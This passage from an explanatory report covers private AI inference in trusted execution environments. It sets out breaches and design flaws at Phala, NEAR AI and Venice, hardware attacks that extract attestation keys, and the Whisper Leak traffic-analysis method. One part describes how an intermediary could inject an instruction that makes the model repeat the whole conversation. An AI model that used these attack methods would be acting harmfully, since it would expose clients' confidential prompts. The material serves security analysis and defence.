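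Miller concludes that the TEE would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. A client can rely on the TEE only if its own software requires an attestation before sending anything. Customers who buy through a marketplace often leave that check to somebody else, so they have to rely on a promise instead.

Miller notes that TEE services handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so they are overrepresented with one provider among the three. But a single company is too small a sample to suggest that TEE services are less secure than others.

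### NEAR AI: a genuine program with a flaw

At NEAR AI, the protection was switched on and the attested program was the one the company had published, but that program was vulnerable. It included SGLang, widely used open-source software for serving language models. SGLang has administrative functions that are supposed to require a password, and an attacker could make one of them run outside code. NEAR AI's configuration never set a password. A proxy, the program that receives requests first, should still have blocked outsiders, but it also had a flaw. Miller dates the attack to between 6 and 8 November 2026.

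NEAR AI dates the possible exposure of confidential requests to 8 November. The intruder used the same server to reach other systems, download account details for about 100 users, and take chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that were not running in a TEE. The company found no sign that the intruder had reached stored conversations from its private chat service.

Attestation could not have warned the clients, because the processor measures a program when it loads, and the intruder's code arrived later, through a weakness in a program that had the right fingerprint. An attestation identifies the loaded code but does not show that it is safe. A clinic that did every check correctly would still have encrypted its patient's notes to a key that the intruder's code might have been able to use.

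A zero-knowledge proof would have protected the correctness of the answer even on the compromised server, but not the secrecy of the notes.

Public code gave outsiders a chance to find the problem. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, has reviewed every version of the software since July. It noted in August that the administrative functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. But it missed the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy. The intruder could also read the published files, though nobody has shown that the intruder used them.

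Few people are paid to look for flaws in the software behind these services. Miller knows of only one professional audit, a 2025 review of dstack, an open-source framework that Phala and NEAR AI both use. Miller knows of no private-inference provider that offers rewards for finding such flaws.

### Venice: a reply key outside the encryption

Venice resells access to models that run in other companies' trusted execution environments (TEEs). The client encrypts its prompt to a key inside the TEE, so Venice cannot read the prompt while relaying it. The TEE encrypts the reply to a second key, which the client supplies. Venice's request format puts this second key outside the encrypted prompt, in a part of the request that Venice's server rewrites every time.

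In November, a security researcher known as KTibow pointed out that an insider at Venice, or an intruder on its servers, could therefore substitute a different key and read the answers. KTibow also reported that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction that makes the model repeat the entire conversation so far. This breaks integrity as well, since the model then answers a prompt that the client did not write. KTibow demonstrated a weakness in the design but did not report that anyone had used it against customers.

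Even a TEE that works correctly can encrypt the answer for the wrong reader here. The client can prevent this by putting a secret reply key inside the encrypted prompt, as in step 4 above. An intermediary could still replace the whole message, but it could not read the clinic's notes or write a reply that the clinic's software would accept.

Four volunteer reviews since March had examined the same code and missed the flaw. Miller did one of them, and Bednar, who had written software for encrypting prompts to Venice, did two. A clinic's IT department can hardly be expected to find a misplaced key that two specialists in this kind of audit overlooked.

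### What the fingerprint leaves out

A fingerprint is also of limited use if it omits important parts of the system. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems that the security company found in Meta's service, including eight severe ones that might have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees. In one case, the machine read certain configuration files only after taking the fingerprint. An insider at Meta could have used those files to load malicious code, and clients would still have seen the approved fingerprint.

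Bednar found several gaps of this kind in the Phala-operated machine that decrypts prompts for Venice. The machine runs a development version of dstack. It also builds its program from source code each time it starts, so the attestation does not identify one fixed file. Nor does the attestation show whether anyone has installed a key that allows administrators to log in. The settings permit error logs that could expose fragments of failed requests.

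This machine passes the decrypted prompt to a second protected machine, which passes it to a third, whose GPU runs the model. Each machine is supposed to check the attestation of the next, and the client relies on these checks because it has verified the code that performs the first one. In Venice's service, the first machine records the result of its check but does not necessarily stop if the check fails.

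The attestation also does not cover the weights or the software that runs the model. The provider could therefore serve a smaller model without changing any fingerprint that the client sees, so Venice's customers get evidence about privacy but hardly any about integrity. An intruder could do the same, as in the 53-hour model replacement that Prime Intellect disclosed. The program can close this gap by hashing the weights when it loads them and including the hash in m, much as a prover commits to its weights.

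Even a complete fingerprint helps only if outsiders can trace it to source code. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, outsiders cannot do this for the firmware that starts confidential machines in Google's cloud, because Google builds it with in-house tools they do not have.

A provider's management systems can also undermine a TEE. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) reports that in a separate incident on 1 June, an attacker used a flaw in the company's cloud interface to add a malicious script to some customers' protected machines. The script may have read passwords and other secrets that the machines decrypt when they start. Attestation could have revealed the change only if the fingerprint covered such scripts and the customer's software compared the fingerprint with the expected value.

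### Attacks by people who can touch the machine

All of these failures involve software, but since 2025 researchers have also published attacks on the hardware, which require physical access to a server. Battering RAM and WireTap, both from autumn 2025, affected machines with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, published a few weeks later, works on the newer DDR5 memory in current servers. DDRop, published in September 2026, affects the current TEEs in both Intel and AMD processors, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Cohere's service uses these processors, as do most others that do not build their own.

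The attacks matter most when they expose the key a chip uses to sign attestations. An attacker with that key can falsely attest that an unprotected computer is a genuine TEE running the approved program. The clinic's software would accept the signature and encrypt the notes to a key the attacker holds. After WireTap, Phala said that "trust collapses" once these keys are extracted.

The attacker also does not need access to the clinic's usual server. If the clinic's software accepts every genuine chip, a key from any chip of the same kind may be enough, including a chip the attacker bought. Chip makers can revoke a stolen key, but only after they learn of the theft.

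After WireTap, Phala decided to drop Intel's older SGX technology and move to Intel TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing. The DDR5 attack then affected TDX too. Phala responded by adding evidence of a machine's location, and is developing a common standard for such evidence, Proof of Cloud, with Intel and other TEE networks. The standard would require a trusted party to confirm that a chip is in a proper data centre before its attestation is accepted. An attestation does not ordinarily prove where the chip is. According to the forum post on physical integrity, even Google's attestations for Intel and AMD machines lack a real endorsement from Google as the operator.

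Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that their products are not designed to resist this kind of physical attack. That limit matters to clients because providers often advertise that "not even we" can read a prompt. The hardware is designed to keep out a provider's administrators and intruders who work over a network, but not a provider that opens its own servers and attaches equipment to them. This gap may not matter much to a clinic that uses a large cloud company, since tampering with a guarded data centre takes planning and risks being seen. It matters far more if the provider is unknown and keeps the machine on its own premises.

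Proof of Cloud reduces the risk by relying on another trusted party to vouch for each machine's location. The data centre's operator can still physically access the hardware.

### What encryption leaves visible

Even a flawless TEE does not hide the size and timing of messages. Services usually send a reply token by token as the model generates it, and encryption barely changes the length of each piece. If every packet carries one token and 20 bytes of overhead, an observer who sees packets of 22 and 28 bytes can infer a two-character token followed by an eight-character one, which fits "no allergy" (counting the space as part of the second token). Many other texts fit too, but a long reply gives the observer hundreds of such clues.

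In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested how much the sizes and timing of encrypted packets reveal about the topic of a conversation. They trained classifiers to recognise questions about the legality of money laundering in traffic from 28 commercial language models. For many of the models, the classifiers separated these conversations from others almost perfectly.

Rare topics are harder to detect because nearly all conversations are unrelated to them, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or therefore also estimated performance with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. For many models, a classifier could still find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. A network observer could thus identify some people who asked about a sensitive subject, such as a particular disease, without decrypting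 anything. The method only detects topics that the observer has chosen in advance and trained a classifier for, and it does not reconstruct prompts.

A TEE does not prevent this, since its packets cross the same network. A service can add random padding, send several tokens together or insert dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or found that each defence reduced the leak but none removed it, and several companies adopted such defences after their study. The clinic can protect itself better by asking for the whole letter at once, which exposes only the letter's total length and the time it took. But the operator can still time the work on its own machine.

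Operators also need some of this information for their business. Venice, for example, checks each customer's account and counts tokens for billing. Apple and Google send requests through relays run by other companies, so their own servers do not see a user's network address. A clinic that pays by the token through a named account has no such anonymity. The provider learns when the clinic is busy and how long its notes and letters are, even if it never reads them.
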